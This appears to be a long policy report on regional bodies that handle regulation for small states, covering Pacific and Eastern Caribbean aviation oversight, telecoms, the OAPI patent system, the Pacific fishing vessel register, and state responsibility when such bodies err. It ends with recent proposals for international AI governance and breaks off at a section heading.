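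The audit dates are an even bigger problem. Nauru was audited when PASO had barely started work, and Samoa only about two years later. The three states with no tie to PASO were all audited in 2010, and they follow American aviation rules, so they were never a close match for the members. ICAO notes that the regional average hardly changed between 2019 and 2025 and concludes that oversight did not improve. But only three of the states were audited in that period, so the scores could not have reflected most changes in the others.

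One figure is slight evidence in PASO's favour. After an audit, a state is supposed to update ICAO on its progress in correcting the problems. In the year to May 2025, four of the seven audited members had done so, and none of the four other states had. PASO has helped members upload information after security audits, so it may have helped here too. However, the figure only covers paperwork, and Fiji was among the states that had sent no updates.

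Security audits would allow a better comparison if ICAO published each state's results, because it has assessed 11 of the region's 13 small states since 2019, and PASO has worked directly on security with Samoa, the Cook Islands and Tonga. ICAO keeps these results confidential and publishes only the regional average, which is 49 per cent.

A fair test would need safety audits of the same states before and after they delegated work to PASO, and of similar states that did not. Future scores may not be directly comparable with past ones, because ICAO is adding another subject to its safety audits after a change to its standards in late 2026. ICAO warns that this could lower the islands' scores further if they do not get more help.

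## Shared regulators, registers and offices that act for several states

PASO can inspect an airport in Tuvalu, but only Tuvalu's government can certify it. Some other regional bodies have more power over companies, and some only appear to. A simple way to compare them is by whose decision binds a company and under which law.

| Body | Founding agreement | Whose decision binds a company | Under which law |
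|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Caribbean Civil Aviation Authority (ECCAA) | 2003 | The authority's director general | The aviation act of the state concerned |
| Eastern Caribbean Telecommunications Authority (ECTEL) | 2000 | In Saint Lucia, the minister, after advice from ECTEL | The telecommunications act of the state concerned |
| African Intellectual Property Organization (OAPI, its French acronym) | 1962, revised at Bangui in 1977 | OAPI's office on patents and trademarks, national courts on infringement | The Bangui Agreement, which serves as law in all 17 members |
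| Pacific Islands Forum Fisheries Agency (FFA) | 1979 | The national licensing authority | The fisheries act of the state concerned, with common licence terms |

By this test only the ECCAA and OAPI are shared regulators. ECTEL mostly advises, and the FFA runs services that strengthen national licensing.

### One aviation authority under six acts

Six states signed the founding agreement of the Eastern Caribbean Civil Aviation Authority (ECCAA) in October 2003: Saint Lucia, Grenada, Dominica, Antigua and Barbuda, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Saint Kitts and Nevis. Each has fewer than 200,000 people. The authority grew out of an older aviation directorate, so the islands already shared some staff and working practices.

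An airline based in Grenada that needs an operating certificate applies to the Eastern Caribbean Civil Aviation Authority (ECCAA). The authority's director general issues the certificate, and the authority can later inspect the airline and fine it for breaking the rules. Grenada's Civil Aviation Act gives the authority its legal standing there. An airline in Saint Lucia would deal with the same officials under a Saint Lucian act. Neither government needs its own inspectors, but both parliaments have to keep their acts up to date.

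The agreement commits each state to pass the laws that the authority needs. SKNIS's *Civil Aviation (ECCAA Agreement)* (2020), a page from the government information service of Saint Kitts and Nevis, reproduces a bill that does this. The bill gives the agreement "the force of law", charges the country's contributions to the treasury's main account, and lets the minister add later amendments by order, so Parliament would not have to vote on each one.

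Under the 2003 text the authority could only recommend regulations, which each state then had to make. The director general, rather than a minister, has since made the Government of Grenada's *Civil Aviation (Safety Management) Regulations* (2025), which require the ECCAA to run a safety programme suited to the size of aviation in each member state. The regulations twice cite other rules as dating from "20XX", probably a leftover from a template for all six countries.

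An official based in Antigua can therefore write binding rules for companies in Grenada. The main political check is that the six states' heads of government appoint the director general, for up to five years at a time. Each state also has one director on a board that decides by majority vote.

The authority charges for certificates and services, and it charges aircraft that use its facilities in the upper airspace. If it runs a deficit, the states cover it in shares that their finance ministers agree on. Disputes between states, or between a state and the authority, go to arbitrators, and the chief justice of the Eastern Caribbean's common supreme court can appoint one if the parties fail to. Airlines cannot use this procedure and would presumably have to contest a refusal under national law.

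### One safety rating for six countries

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rates the authorities that oversee foreign airlines flying to the United States. It puts those that meet ICAO's standards in Category 1 and the rest in Category 2. According to the FAA's *IASA Results Definitions*, a lack of necessary laws is enough for Category 2, even if the inspectors do their work well.

The six states had the FAA's Category 1 rating by March 2006. A speaker quoted in the Vincentian newspaper Searchlight (2006) said that passing matching legislation in every parliament had been one of the significant challenges. Searchlight also reported that the FAA planned to return after six months to check that the shared authority was still providing effective oversight. The rating helped all six states, including islands that could hardly have staffed a full authority of their own.

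On 8 May 2020 the FAA (2020) moved all six to Category 2 together. Two days later, their leaders met to discuss the decision. The OECS's *Communiqué* (2020), from the Organisation of Eastern Caribbean States, explains that the FAA had reviewed the authority in 2019 and made 14 recommendations. The ECCAA had carried out 11 of them. The other three required legal changes in every member state:

- each government had to issue and publish regulations on safety oversight;
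- each had to legislate for Article 83 bis of the Chicago Convention, which lets the country where an aircraft is registered transfer safety duties to the country where its operator is based;
- each had to let the director general make and revise operating regulations.

The ECCAA could fix its own procedures but could not pass an act in Dominica. A shared regulator that depends on matching laws has to wait for the slowest government. If each of six governments independently has a 90 per cent chance of finishing its changes on time, the chance that all six do so is only 53 per cent. If each has an 80 per cent chance, it falls to 26 per cent.

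The leaders also agreed to pay their arrears to the authority and considered copying Antigua and Barbuda, which earmarks airport fees for its contribution. The communiqué emphasizes that the outstanding points were regulatory and cast no doubt on the safety of the region's airports and airlines. That may be right, but the FAA rates oversight, and the director general's lack of power to update the rules was a weakness in it.

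Recovery has been slow. Searchlight (2022) reported that in May 2022 the ministers agreed to help give the director general more say over regulation. Two years later, according to Antigua.news' *Antigua and Barbuda, OECS aims to regain top airport rating* (2024), the authority still needed more autonomy from direct political influence. Grenada's regulations of March 2025 suggest that at least one state had granted it that autonomy.

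FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025), a ratings list from April 2025, puts the six states in a single Category 2 entry. In late 2025 Anthony Whittier, the ECCAA's director general, announced that all the major regulatory reforms were complete. The FAA still had to make a preliminary visit and then a formal assessment, according to Antigua News Room's *ECCAA Says Process Toward Category One Restoration Now Advancing*. That December, Antigua and Barbuda's aviation minister, Charles Fernandez, told parliament that his country could not regain Category 1 until every island in the system met the standard (Antigua News Room's *Fernandez Says Antigua Preparing for Critical Aviation Audit* (2025)). ICAO runs a support programme for what it calls a "Multistate Civil Aviation Authority" and still lists regaining Category 1 among its goals.

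The same FAA list shows that countries with a common regulator share one rating, while those that share only inspectors each have their own. Montserrat also belongs to the OECS, but Britain oversees its aviation, so it shares Britain's Category 1 rating, as the trade publication ch-aviation noted when the others lost theirs. Samoa uses PASO's inspectors but issues its own certificates, and it is listed separately in Category 1. Trinidad and Tobago and Suriname, both members of CASSOS, also have their own ratings.

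The downgrade restricts airlines based in the six states, so American airlines can still bring tourists. The local airlines can keep their existing American services, and can add new ones if they hire aircraft and crews from a properly supervised carrier. The main loss is that they cannot expand to the United States with their own aircraft. Village Voice News (2025) therefore overstated the harm when it called the downgrade an economic stranglehold on islands where tourism makes up more than 60 per cent of the economy.

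### Telecommunications: regional advice, national licences

Five of the six countries, all but Antigua and Barbuda, chose a much weaker arrangement for telecommunications when they signed the treaty creating the Eastern Caribbean Telecommunications Authority (ECTEL) in May 2000. The World Bank's *Eastern Caribbean Telecommunications Authority (ECTEL)* describes ECTEL as the regulatory body for its member states and counts the national commissions as part of it. The regional office itself has much less power than this suggests. Eight of the 18 functions listed for ECTEL in *Treaty Establishing the Eastern Caribbean Telecommunications Authority* (2023), published by Saint Lucia's Attorney General's Chambers, begin with the word "recommend", and none is granting licences.

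A company that wants an individual licence to run a mobile network in Saint Lucia applies to the National Telecommunications Regulatory Commission, which must immediately pass the application to ECTEL. ECTEL reviews the company's technical and financial position and makes a recommendation, which the commission sends to the minister with the application. The minister must consider the recommendation along with matters such as competition and investment, but nothing in that list obliges the minister to follow it. The commission itself reviews applications for simpler licences, which have the same terms for every applicant.

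The company therefore holds a Saint Lucian licence and needs another from each country where it wants to operate. If it breaks the terms, ECTEL can recommend suspending or revoking the licence, but the government decides. Radio frequencies are handled more centrally. ECTEL receives applications and manages the spectrum for its members, partly because radio signals cross between islands.

Managing spectrum also earns ECTEL royalties, and any surplus goes back to the states. If there is a deficit, the states must pay their contributions within 60 days of a written request. The ministers can suspend the vote of a state that falls more than a year behind.

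When two licensees are in dispute, a government can ask ECTEL for an opinion, which is due within 30 days, or refer the case for arbitration. If both companies agree, ECTEL can resolve the dispute itself. These procedures cover disputes between companies, so a company that loses its licence would presumably have to challenge the minister in the national courts.

ECTEL's effect on prices and coverage is hard to measure, because other Caribbean countries opened their telephone markets to competition at about the same time. ECTEL has more clearly had difficulty updating the law. ECTEL (2016) said that the existing acts did not cover mergers or the convergence of technologies such as telephone and internet services. It proposed a common bill to replace them, and was still redrafting the bill in November 2019.

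The drafts also changed who would set policy. In the April 2016 version, the minister would implement "the policy set by ECTEL" (ECTEL, 2016). Under ECTEL's *Electronic Communications Bill* (2019), the minister would set the policy after consulting ECTEL. This change, which the drafts do not explain, moved power back towards the national governments.

The two authorities serve almost the same countries, so population and law cannot explain why one is so much weaker. Outside pressure probably explains part of the difference. An airline needs foreign regulators to trust the authority that certified it, whereas a telephone company in Dominica mainly needs permission from Dominica, and a bad licensing decision there does not lower Grenada's rating. Ministers also have more reason to keep control of telephone licences, because these affect local prices and investment.

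### OAPI: one law and one office for 17 countries

OAPI has gone furthest in replacing national institutions. In September 1962, twelve African heads of state agreed in Libreville to create a joint office for industrial property, which covers patents, trademarks and designs. According to *OAPI*, a book chapter on its history, Madagascar's departure was one reason the members revised the agreement in Bangui in 1977, when the body took its present name. Two of the members, Cameroon and Côte d'Ivoire, have tens of millions of people each, so OAPI is better evidence about pooling by states with limited capacity than by states with small populations.

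Each member of the other three bodies has its own act. OAPI's 17 members share a single text, the Bangui Agreement, which serves as national law in each of them (OAPI, *Bangui Agreement*). Most of them were under French rule and have legal systems in which a ratified treaty can take effect without a separate act of parliament. Commonwealth countries would usually need an act first, though it could be as short as the Saint Kitts and Nevis bill.

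Suppose a company in Senegal invents a water pump. It can file for a patent with the Senegalese administration or with OAPI's headquarters in Yaoundé, Cameroon, and the filing counts as a national one in every member state. If OAPI grants the patent, it is valid in all 17. According to OAPI's *System operation*, no national systems exist alongside the regional one, so the company cannot get a patent for Senegal alone.

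If OAPI refuses the application, the company can appeal to a commission within the organisation. If a competitor in Togo copies the pump, the company sues in a Togolese court, which applies the Bangui Agreement. The UN's intellectual property agency, WIPO, notes that a national court's ruling on OAPI law binds the other members. This gives the system some of the benefits of a common court without creating one, but it also means that a judge's mistake in one country can spread to the 16 others.

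Applicants pay OAPI fees to file, and patent owners pay further fees to keep their patents in force. National governments still have to provide courts, but none of them has to train patent examiners or maintain a patents act. OAPI probably saves national governments more work than any of the other three bodies does.

OAPI's common law is also easier to change. The latest revision, signed in December 2015, needed ratification by 12 of the 17 members. Cameroon became the twelfth in 2020, according to Managing IP's *IP developments in Africa's OAPI region*. By contrast, amendments to the ECCAA agreement or the ECTEL treaty need every member's acceptance. If each of 17 states had a 90 per cent chance of ratifying on time, all 17 would do so about 17 per cent of the time, while at least 12 would do so more than 99 per cent of the time. Reaching 12 ratifications took about five years, so requiring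 all 17 could have delayed the revision much longer.

OAPI has grown from 12 founders to 17 members, which suggests that governments find it worth joining but does not show that its patents have helped local inventors. Although its decisions apply across its member states, WIPO records that OAPI has no online register, only a monthly online gazette in French that goes back to 2013. A business in Portuguese-speaking Guinea-Bissau may therefore struggle to find out whether someone else already owns a right there.

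### The Pacific's register of fishing vessels

The FFA gets results with much less legal power. Its members drew up its convention in 1979, when coastal states were claiming control of fishing up to 200 nautical miles from shore. These claims left tiny governments with huge areas of ocean to police. The agency still describes itself as advisory (FFA, 2024), and its members keep the power to license ships and punish offenders.

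Members of the Pacific Islands Forum Fisheries Agency (FFA) share a set of minimum conditions for access to their waters. *The Harmonised Minimum Terms and Conditions for Access by Fishing Vessels* (2022), the current version, covers catch records, observers on board, transfers of fish between ships, satellite monitoring and good standing on the FFA's register. The terms become binding in a member's waters only when its government puts them into its own regulations or licences. Members have kept the terms up to date, for example by adding a clause on observer safety after the 2014 version.

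A foreign ship must be on the register before any FFA member will license it, according to the contractor Eighty Options. It must also carry standard markings and report its position automatically to the FFA's satellite tracking system. Without a shared system, each island government would have to identify and track the ship alone.

Suppose a ship fishes illegally in the waters of Solomon Islands, escapes before a patrol boat arrives, and loses its good standing on the register. Every FFA member can see the ship's status, and good standing is one of the common terms, so each should refuse it a new licence. The FFA does not cancel the ship's existing licences, because it did not issue them. To restore the ship's good standing, the operator must apply through the FFA's online register, with recent, dated photographs of the ship.

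Members have to catch a ship that keeps fishing without a licence, and satellite tracking helps only while the ship's transmitter is working. Under a 1992 treaty on surveillance, two members can agree to let one's patrol boats work in the other's waters. A national court then hears the prosecution, and the owner can appeal in the usual way. It is less clear which court, if any, could overturn the ship's loss of good standing, which can cost the owner far more than a fine.

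Because tuna migrate, a ban by one country has little effect. With invented figures, suppose a ship makes a profit of US$300,000 a year in each of six countries' waters. If one country bans it, the ship loses at most US$300,000 and can recover part of that by following the fish into neighbouring waters. If all six refuse it, the ship loses US$1.8 million. The register lets the countries impose this larger penalty together while each keeps the right to issue licences.

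One government could still be tempted to license the banned ship and keep the fee. Its neighbours would notice if the ship appeared on the tracking system in that country's waters. They could then stop honouring bans that mattered to that government, and if fleets no longer feared breaking the rules, it would lose licence fees worth more than the one it gained. The arrangement lasts because access to the fish is valuable and each government keeps its own licence revenue.

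The fleets also help pay for the agency. Charges on vessels probably explain why the FFA raised a much larger share of its income itself than the Forum's secretariat did, though donors and rich members still covered more than half of the FFA's budget.

While governments were setting up a wider commission for Pacific tuna, FFA reported in *The Harmonised Minimum Terms and Conditions for Foreign Fishing Vessel Access* (2003) that its members applied the common terms comprehensively in their own waters. This is the agency's own assessment, not a count of violations. Attendance at its meetings is an independent sign of how much governments value the agency. FFA's *25th Annual Forum Fisheries Committee (FFC) Ministers Meeting Communique* (2026) shows all 17 members at the meeting in Wellington, 16 of them represented by ministers.

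The system's main gap is the high seas, where a ship needs no licence from an island government. In September 2026 the Pacific Islands Forum's leaders were still calling for urgent action to eliminate illegal fishing there, according to Ligaiula's *Forum leaders tighten Pacific position on oceans, fisheries and deep sea minerals* (2026). They also endorsed a fisheries strategy to 2035 whose aims include protecting members' sovereign rights, which suggests they have no plans to hand licensing to the FFA.

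### Conditions that a new field would lack

The six ECCAA members share a supreme court and a currency, the Eastern Caribbean dollar. The common court makes it more likely that six similar acts will keep the same meaning, and the common currency simplifies regional fees. But the two together are not enough to produce a shared regulator, since ECTEL's five members have both and their ministers kept control of licensing.

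Shared bodies can work without a common court or currency. Fourteen of OAPI's 17 members use one of two currencies called the CFA franc, and the other three have their own. The FFA's members have no common court or currency. They can do without them because each government issues its own licences and collects its own fees.

In all four cases, companies need permission and can pay for it. Airlines need certificates, telephone companies need spectrum, inventors want patents and fishing fleets want access to tuna. Their fees give a regional body some income that does not depend on annual budgets, although the ECCAA's arrears show that government money is still needed. Paying fees also gives companies a reason to complain when the service is poor.

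Timing may also matter. OAPI began soon after most of its members became independent, and the FFA began as governments were taking control of their new fishing zones. The ECCAA took over from a regional directorate. In all three cases, few national officials had jobs to lose. ECTEL began when ministers already controlled telephone licensing, and it ended up with less power over companies than the ECCAA.

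A new field would have the same advantage of timing, because governments would not yet have national offices to protect. Whether it had a common court or currency would depend on the region, since the Eastern Caribbean could offer both and the Pacific neither. It would lack the decades of practice that let aviation inspectors in Saint Lucia and Washington check the same things.

Fees would be the hardest thing to replace. Foreign fleets pay Pacific governments because the fish are there, but a company that can work anywhere has no such reason to pay a small island state. With few local companies to charge, a shared office would have to rely on grants or on member contributions, which both PASO and the ECCAA have had trouble collecting.

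## Who is responsible when a regional body does a state's work

A state usually stays bound by a treaty obligation when it gives the work to a regional body. Grenada, for example, still owes other governments proper oversight of its airlines when the Eastern Caribbean Civil Aviation Authority (ECCAA) does the inspecting. A few treaties change this rule.

When a regional body's work for a state goes wrong, another government may accuse the state of breaking the treaty, which is a question of responsibility under international law. Injured people may also sue for damages in a national court, which is a question of liability. A state can be responsible for a regional body's mistake even when the body is immune from lawsuits.

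### The rule in aviation

Under ICAO's manual on regional bodies, a state may delegate safety functions but not the responsibility for them. The state must keep enough capacity to monitor the body's work. According to Ratajczyk, ICAO audited the European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, and then linked the findings to each member state's audit results.

Monitoring a regional body is hard for a government that joined because it had no specialists. States could rely on regular reports, a supervisory board and audits, as they do with their own agencies. Ratajczyk argues that monitoring should not mean repeating the body's inspections, which would defeat the purpose of sharing.

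It is less clear how much of a national office ICAO expects a state to keep. One of its annexes requires each state to name a dangerous goods authority "within its administration", yet ICAO accepted the ECCAA in that role. ICAO was stricter about accident investigation, where a team drafting an amendment in 2013 thought that a regional investigator could not replace a national one. Ratajczyk disagreed, citing an official's estimate that 50 to 60 states could not support a permanent investigation authority. Such a state might appoint one person to satisfy the rule on paper and still be unable to investigate a crash.

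The one exception is Article 83 bis of the Chicago Convention, which lets the state where an aircraft is registered transfer certain duties to another state, along with responsibility for them. Other states that have accepted the article must respect the transfer once they have notice of it. But only states can be parties to the convention, so a state cannot use the article to transfer its responsibility to a regional body.

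### A wrong certificate, step by step

Suppose a regional inspector approves an airline in state A without noticing that it has skipped essential maintenance. The airline gets its certificate, and one of its aircraft crashes in state B, killing people there. State B wants to hold someone responsible.

The UN's International Law Commission, a group of legal experts, has written articles on the responsibility of states (2001) and of international organizations (2011). Neither set is a treaty. Ratajczyk notes that lawyers regard the articles on states as largely a statement of existing law, while those on organizations are based on much less practice.

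Under the United Nations' *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, B must show that the conduct is attributable to A and that it breached one of A's international obligations. If an official of A signed the certificate, attribution is easy because the official acted for A, no matter who employed the inspector.

If the regional body issued the certificate itself, B can rely on Article 5, which attributes to a state the conduct of a body outside the government that national law empowers to exercise governmental authority (quoted in Viñuales and Hailes 2026, *Article 5*). A regulator that issues certificates under A's aviation act seems to fit. Ratajczyk reaches the same result by treating the regional body as A's agent.

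State A would have a weak defence if it argued that the body is a separate legal person and that states do not normally answer for the acts of organizations they belong to. The convention had already placed the duty on A. If the defence worked, a government could escape almost any treaty duty by setting up an organization to perform it.

The crash alone does not prove a breach. B would still need evidence that A's oversight fell short of the convention's requirements. A will find it harder to defend itself if it never asked whether the regional body's inspectors were competent. A could also be in breach without any crash, because responsibility under international law does not depend on damage.

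B might also bring a claim against the regional body. The International Law Commission's *Responsibility of international organizations* (2011) covers wrongful acts by organizations and the responsibility of states in connection with them. But B would have to show that the body has its own international legal personality, that B has recognised that personality, and that the body broke an obligation binding on it. The body is not a party to the Chicago Convention. Ratajczyk suggests that the duty of effective safety oversight may also exist under general international law, which would bind the body, but admits that this is controversial.

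The 2011 articles also hold a member state responsible for an organization's conduct in some circumstances. One is when the state uses the organization to get around its own obligation, which would not include an inspector's honest mistake. Another is when the state has led the injured party to rely on its responsibility, so a public promise by A to stand behind the regional body's certificates could make A responsible.

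This reasoning remains largely untested. In 2014, Ratajczyk found no case in which an international court had ruled on a failure of safety oversight. B would more likely restrict A's airlines than sue, and possibly those of every state that uses the same regulator, as the United States did with the six ECCAA states. Unlike a legal claim against A, such restrictions could penalise neighbours that had nothing to do with the certificate.

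### Compensation for the victims

The victims' families would probably sue the airline first. An international convention sets common rules for an airline's liability to its passengers, but no equivalent covers regulators. A claim against a regulator therefore depends on national law and on the regional body's founding agreement.

Courts in some common law countries have allowed negligence claims over failures in safety oversight. In the English case *Perrett v Collins* (1998), a passenger was injured after an inspector acting for the aviation authority missed a fault in an aircraft. The court held that the defendants owed the passenger a duty of care. In *Swanson v Canada* (1991), the regulator warned an unsafe small airline but failed to act when the airline did not improve, although a senior official had predicted that a fatal accident was virtually certain. The court held the government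 liable after one happened.

The Canadian case suggests a risk for states that share inspectors. If a member of the Pacific Aviation Safety Office (PASO) receives a report of serious faults and ignores it, the report becomes evidence against its government. In the United States, by contrast, the Supreme Court held in 1984 that the Federal Aviation Administration's choice to rely on spot checks was a policy decision, which the law protects from damages claims.

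A regional body may also have immunity. The ECCAA's founding agreement protects the authority and its employees from legal process over their official acts unless the authority waives the protection. The ECCAA has this immunity even though it issues certificates, a combination that ICAO would not accept for PASO. A family in Grenada harmed by the authority's mistake might therefore have no claim against it, and have to sue the airline or their own government instead.

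PASO's treaty instead requires members to protect its inspectors from the cost of lawsuits over the "appropriate performance of their duties". This makes sense for inspectors who work under a national authority. But it is unclear whether a negligent inspection counts as "appropriate", and an inspector accused of negligence is the one who would need the protection.

Only three of the ten founding agreements that Ratajczyk examined have rules on liability. EASA's rules require it to pay for the damage it causes, and the EU budget covers the cost. Ratajczyk recommends stricter liability rules for bodies with more power and suggests insurance as one way to cover claims. For a body that depends on members' contributions, the premium would be another fixed cost.

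Suing in state B is also difficult, because B's courts might not recognise the regional body as a legal person and A would probably claim immunity as a foreign state. Courts in Europe often check whether an organization offers victims another remedy before they accept its immunity, so a claims procedure in the founding agreement could help both the victims and the organization.

### How treaties make room for regional bodies

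The World Trade Organization's Trade Facilitation Agreement sets rules for moving goods through customs. Under the text in TFA Database's *The Trade Facilitation Agreement*, members of a customs union or regional economic arrangement "may adopt regional approaches to assist in the implementation of their obligations", including by setting up and using regional bodies. According to the TFA Database, the agreement still binds each WTO member individually, so under this general clause the regional body only assists.

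The agreement goes further on one small task, running an enquiry point to answer traders' questions and supply customs forms. Each member must provide one, but according to TFA Facility's *The Trade Facilitation Agreement*, it may join a regional enquiry point instead. The treaty text on Qanoon.om, an Omani legal website, limits this to "common procedures", so an island would presumably still have to answer questions about rules that only it applies. The regional body replaces the national office for common procedures, but each member keeps its own customs law.

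Small economies had earlier asked for explicit permission to use regional bodies for three other WTO agreements, on food safety and animal and plant health, technical standards for products, and intellectual property. They revised their proposals twice after other members raised concerns, and said they did not want to change anyone's obligations. In October 2006 a WTO committee recommended that the General Council, which runs the organization between ministerial meetings, allow this. Under the committee's report, reprinted in the WTO's *Work Programme on Small Economies* (2025), each state remains legally responsible for its own notifications and other duties. The committee also asked donors to consider the advantages of giving aid through the regional body. The recommendation covers technical support, so the regional body again only assists its members, whereas OAPI, which has a common patent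 law, already did far more for its African members.

Some treaties have a clause that lets a regional economic integration organization become a party in its own right. Such an organization is a group, such as the European Union, to which states have transferred powers over the treaty's subject. The EU had joined more than 70 treaties through these clauses by 2011. The 1992 UN climate convention, which has such a clause, requires the organization to declare the extent of its powers and to decide with its member states who is responsible for which duties.

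These clauses do not replace national law by themselves. EU law can, because many EU rules apply directly in member states, whereas most CARICOM rules still need a national act. The EU's acceptance of the Trade Facilitation Agreement for itself and its member states counted as one acceptance for each of those states, according to the European Commission's *Agreement on Trade Facilitation* (2015). In WTO disputes, however, the EU answers for breaches that its member states commit while carrying out EU law. Such a clause would not help PASO, which is a specialised aviation body and not an economic community.

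The most complete example comes from nuclear safeguards, the records and inspections used to check that nuclear material does not go into weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets states conclude safeguards agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) individually or together. IAEA guidance therefore calls the office the agency deals with the "State or regional authority".

In the EU, that regional authority is the European Commission, acting for the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom). A nuclear plant in Belgium keeps its records under Euratom rules that bind it directly, and sends its reports to the Commission, which passes information on to the IAEA. Both Euratom and the IAEA can inspect the plant, and the IAEA draws its own conclusions. Euratom's member states without nuclear weapons are themselves parties to the 1973 safeguards agreement, along with Euratom and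 the IAEA.

Euratom therefore replaces much of the national law on accounting for nuclear material, as well as the office that would apply it. Because Britain was leaving Euratom, Parliament passed the Nuclear Safeguards Act in 2018, and the national nuclear regulator had to build its own safeguards system before Euratom's stopped applying. States can still keep their own staff. Finland, for example, has a national safeguards inspectorate alongside Euratom's.

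| Arrangement | What the regional body does | Who answers to other parties |
|---|---|---|
| Trade Facilitation Agreement, general clause | Assists | Each WTO member |
| Trade Facilitation Agreement, enquiry points | Replaces the office for common procedures | Each WTO member |
| WTO recommendation for small economies, 2006 | Assists | Each WTO member |
| Clauses for regional economic integration organizations | Can replace national law, if members have given it that power | The organization, its members or both, depending on the treaty |
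| Euratom safeguards | Replaces much of the national law and the office | The states and Euratom, each for its own duties under the agreement |

Euratom is a poor guide to what small states could do quickly, because it has a court, a large budget and a 1957 treaty that gives it power over companies. But the IAEA does not require a regional authority to have those features before working with it. It also works with the joint safeguards agency of Argentina and Brazil, in which inspectors from one country check plants in the other.

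### What has to stay national

Even with such a clause, a regional body needs authority under national law, as PASO's inspectors do. Ratajczyk explains that in EU and US law, an authority can delegate its powers only if a statute clearly allows it. Even rich states can get this wrong. Sweden, Norway and Denmark oversaw Scandinavian Airlines through a joint office, but when ICAO audited Norway in 2006, it found no evidence of an appropriate legal basis for the arrangement.

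Ordinary legislation can give a regional body the authority it lacks to carry out inspections and issue licences. Powers over criminal law, searches, courts and public money are harder to share because constitutions often protect them. The details vary between countries, so each government considering a regional body would need its own legal opinion.

Commonwealth constitutions generally allow a court to convict someone only of an offence defined in written law. A regional body can draft the offence, but parliament has to enact it or authorise someone else to do so. In much of the Commonwealth Caribbean, a director of public prosecutions can take over or stop a criminal case, so a shared regulator could investigate a company and pass on the evidence but could not guarantee a prosecution. The power to impose administrative fines is easier to share, and the ECCAA already has it.

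Inspectors can enter a company's premises without force if the company has agreed to this as a condition of its licence. Entering against its will normally requires a power in national law, often a warrant from a local court, and police to carry it out. Even Euratom relies on national officials for this. If a plant refuses an inspection, the European Commission can obtain an order from the president of the EU's Court of Justice, and national authorities must then get the inspectors in.

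Court functions are the hardest to transfer to a regional body. In 2004 Jamaica's parliament passed acts to send final appeals to the new Caribbean Court of Justice instead of the Privy Council in London. The Privy Council struck down the acts in 2005 because parliament had not used the special procedure that the constitution required. A regional appeal panel for licensing decisions would be less ambitious, particularly if companies could still go to a national court afterwards. But a government could not assume that an ordinary act would make the panel's decisions final.

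Parliament also controls spending. A permanent charge on the treasury, like the one in Saint Kitts and Nevis's ECCAA bill, avoids an annual vote, but a later parliament could still repeal it.

### Whether delegation blurs accountability

Critics of delegation can point to the Scandinavian case, in which the heads of three national authorities signed a single certificate for the airline. Ratajczyk argues that this made it unclear which authority was responsible for the airline's safety. A regional body could make the problem worse, because a minister can blame the body, the body can reply that it only gave advice, and victims may find that the body has immunity.

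Governments can also divide up work in this way without a regional body. In the United States, private individuals and companies at one point carried out more than 90 per cent of the FAA's certification activities. Half of the 32 European states in one survey used inspectors from outside organizations in 2008. Those states still had the treaty duty, so foreign governments could still hold them responsible.

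A treaty can also name the responsible party in advance. When Iraq and Jordan set up a joint cargo airline in the 1980s, they agreed that Jordan would register the aircraft and that both governments would answer for them "jointly and severally", so another country could bring its complaint to either one. Under the Outer Space Treaty, an international organization shares responsibility for its activities in space with any of its members that have joined the treaty. The operating agreement for Inmarsat, a satellite organization, made the members' responsibility secondary to the organization's.

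These choices have very different consequences for a small state. Suppose the crash in state B leads to a valid claim for US$60 million. If the regional body and its six members are jointly and severally responsible, B can demand the whole sum from any one of them. A country of 100,000 people would owe US$600 per person and would then have to recover the others' shares from them. If the members' responsibility is secondary, B has to claim from the regional body first, but this protects the members only if the body has insurance or money of its own.

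A rule naming the responsible party binds only the states that have agreed to it. Six governments can agree that their regional body will pay for its mistakes, but that does not stop an outside state from claiming against one of them. To change the outside state's rights, the rule has to be in a treaty that state has joined. The regional agreement can then settle how the members divide the cost.

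Officials at several regional aviation bodies told Ratajczyk that worries about sovereignty and responsibility help explain why governments hesitate to give such bodies real power. But if governments could pass all responsibility to these bodies, they might stop paying attention to safety. As a compromise, Ratajczyk proposes that if states ever amend the Chicago Convention, they make the most powerful regional bodies jointly and severally responsible with their members.

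A treaty that names the state as the responsible party would answer most of the legal objection, since B would know whom to approach. It would do less to answer the practical objection, because a government with nobody able to read an inspection report might be unable to prevent the accident even if it is clearly responsible. The treaty would also have to require a minimum national staff, and someone would have to pay for it.

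## What an AI agency might require by law, and which parts could be shared

As of early December 2026, no international AI agency admits only states with AI laws, and governments are still discussing whether to set up any agency at all. In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). The United States and China did not join them (The Hague Insider, *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI*, 2026). On 24 November, the UN Secretary-General urged governments to establish safeguards within a year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026).

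EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reports that Britain, which will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027, has proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) warns that global guardrails would need the United States and China to take part.

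Small states can join one new AI organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding treaty in Shanghai, as Stan reported in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026). Brunei, with fewer than half a million people, signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported that by November the organisation had 38 founding members and was still preparing to become fully operational.

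The aims of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization include international cooperation, wider access to AI, and safe and ethical AI, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). The summary of the treaty in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026) mentions no laws that members must pass. Before the signing, a Chinese official said membership was open to any willing government, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. The organisation therefore appears not to require members to pass any laws, though it could add such a requirement later.

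The Council of Europe's AI convention is binding, the first such international AI treaty according to GPPi, a Berlin think tank. But GPPi expects the treaty's exemptions for private-sector regulation and national security to weaken it. An agency that checked members' AI laws would be new, so the conditions it would likely set can only be inferred from proposals.

### Certifying countries by their laws

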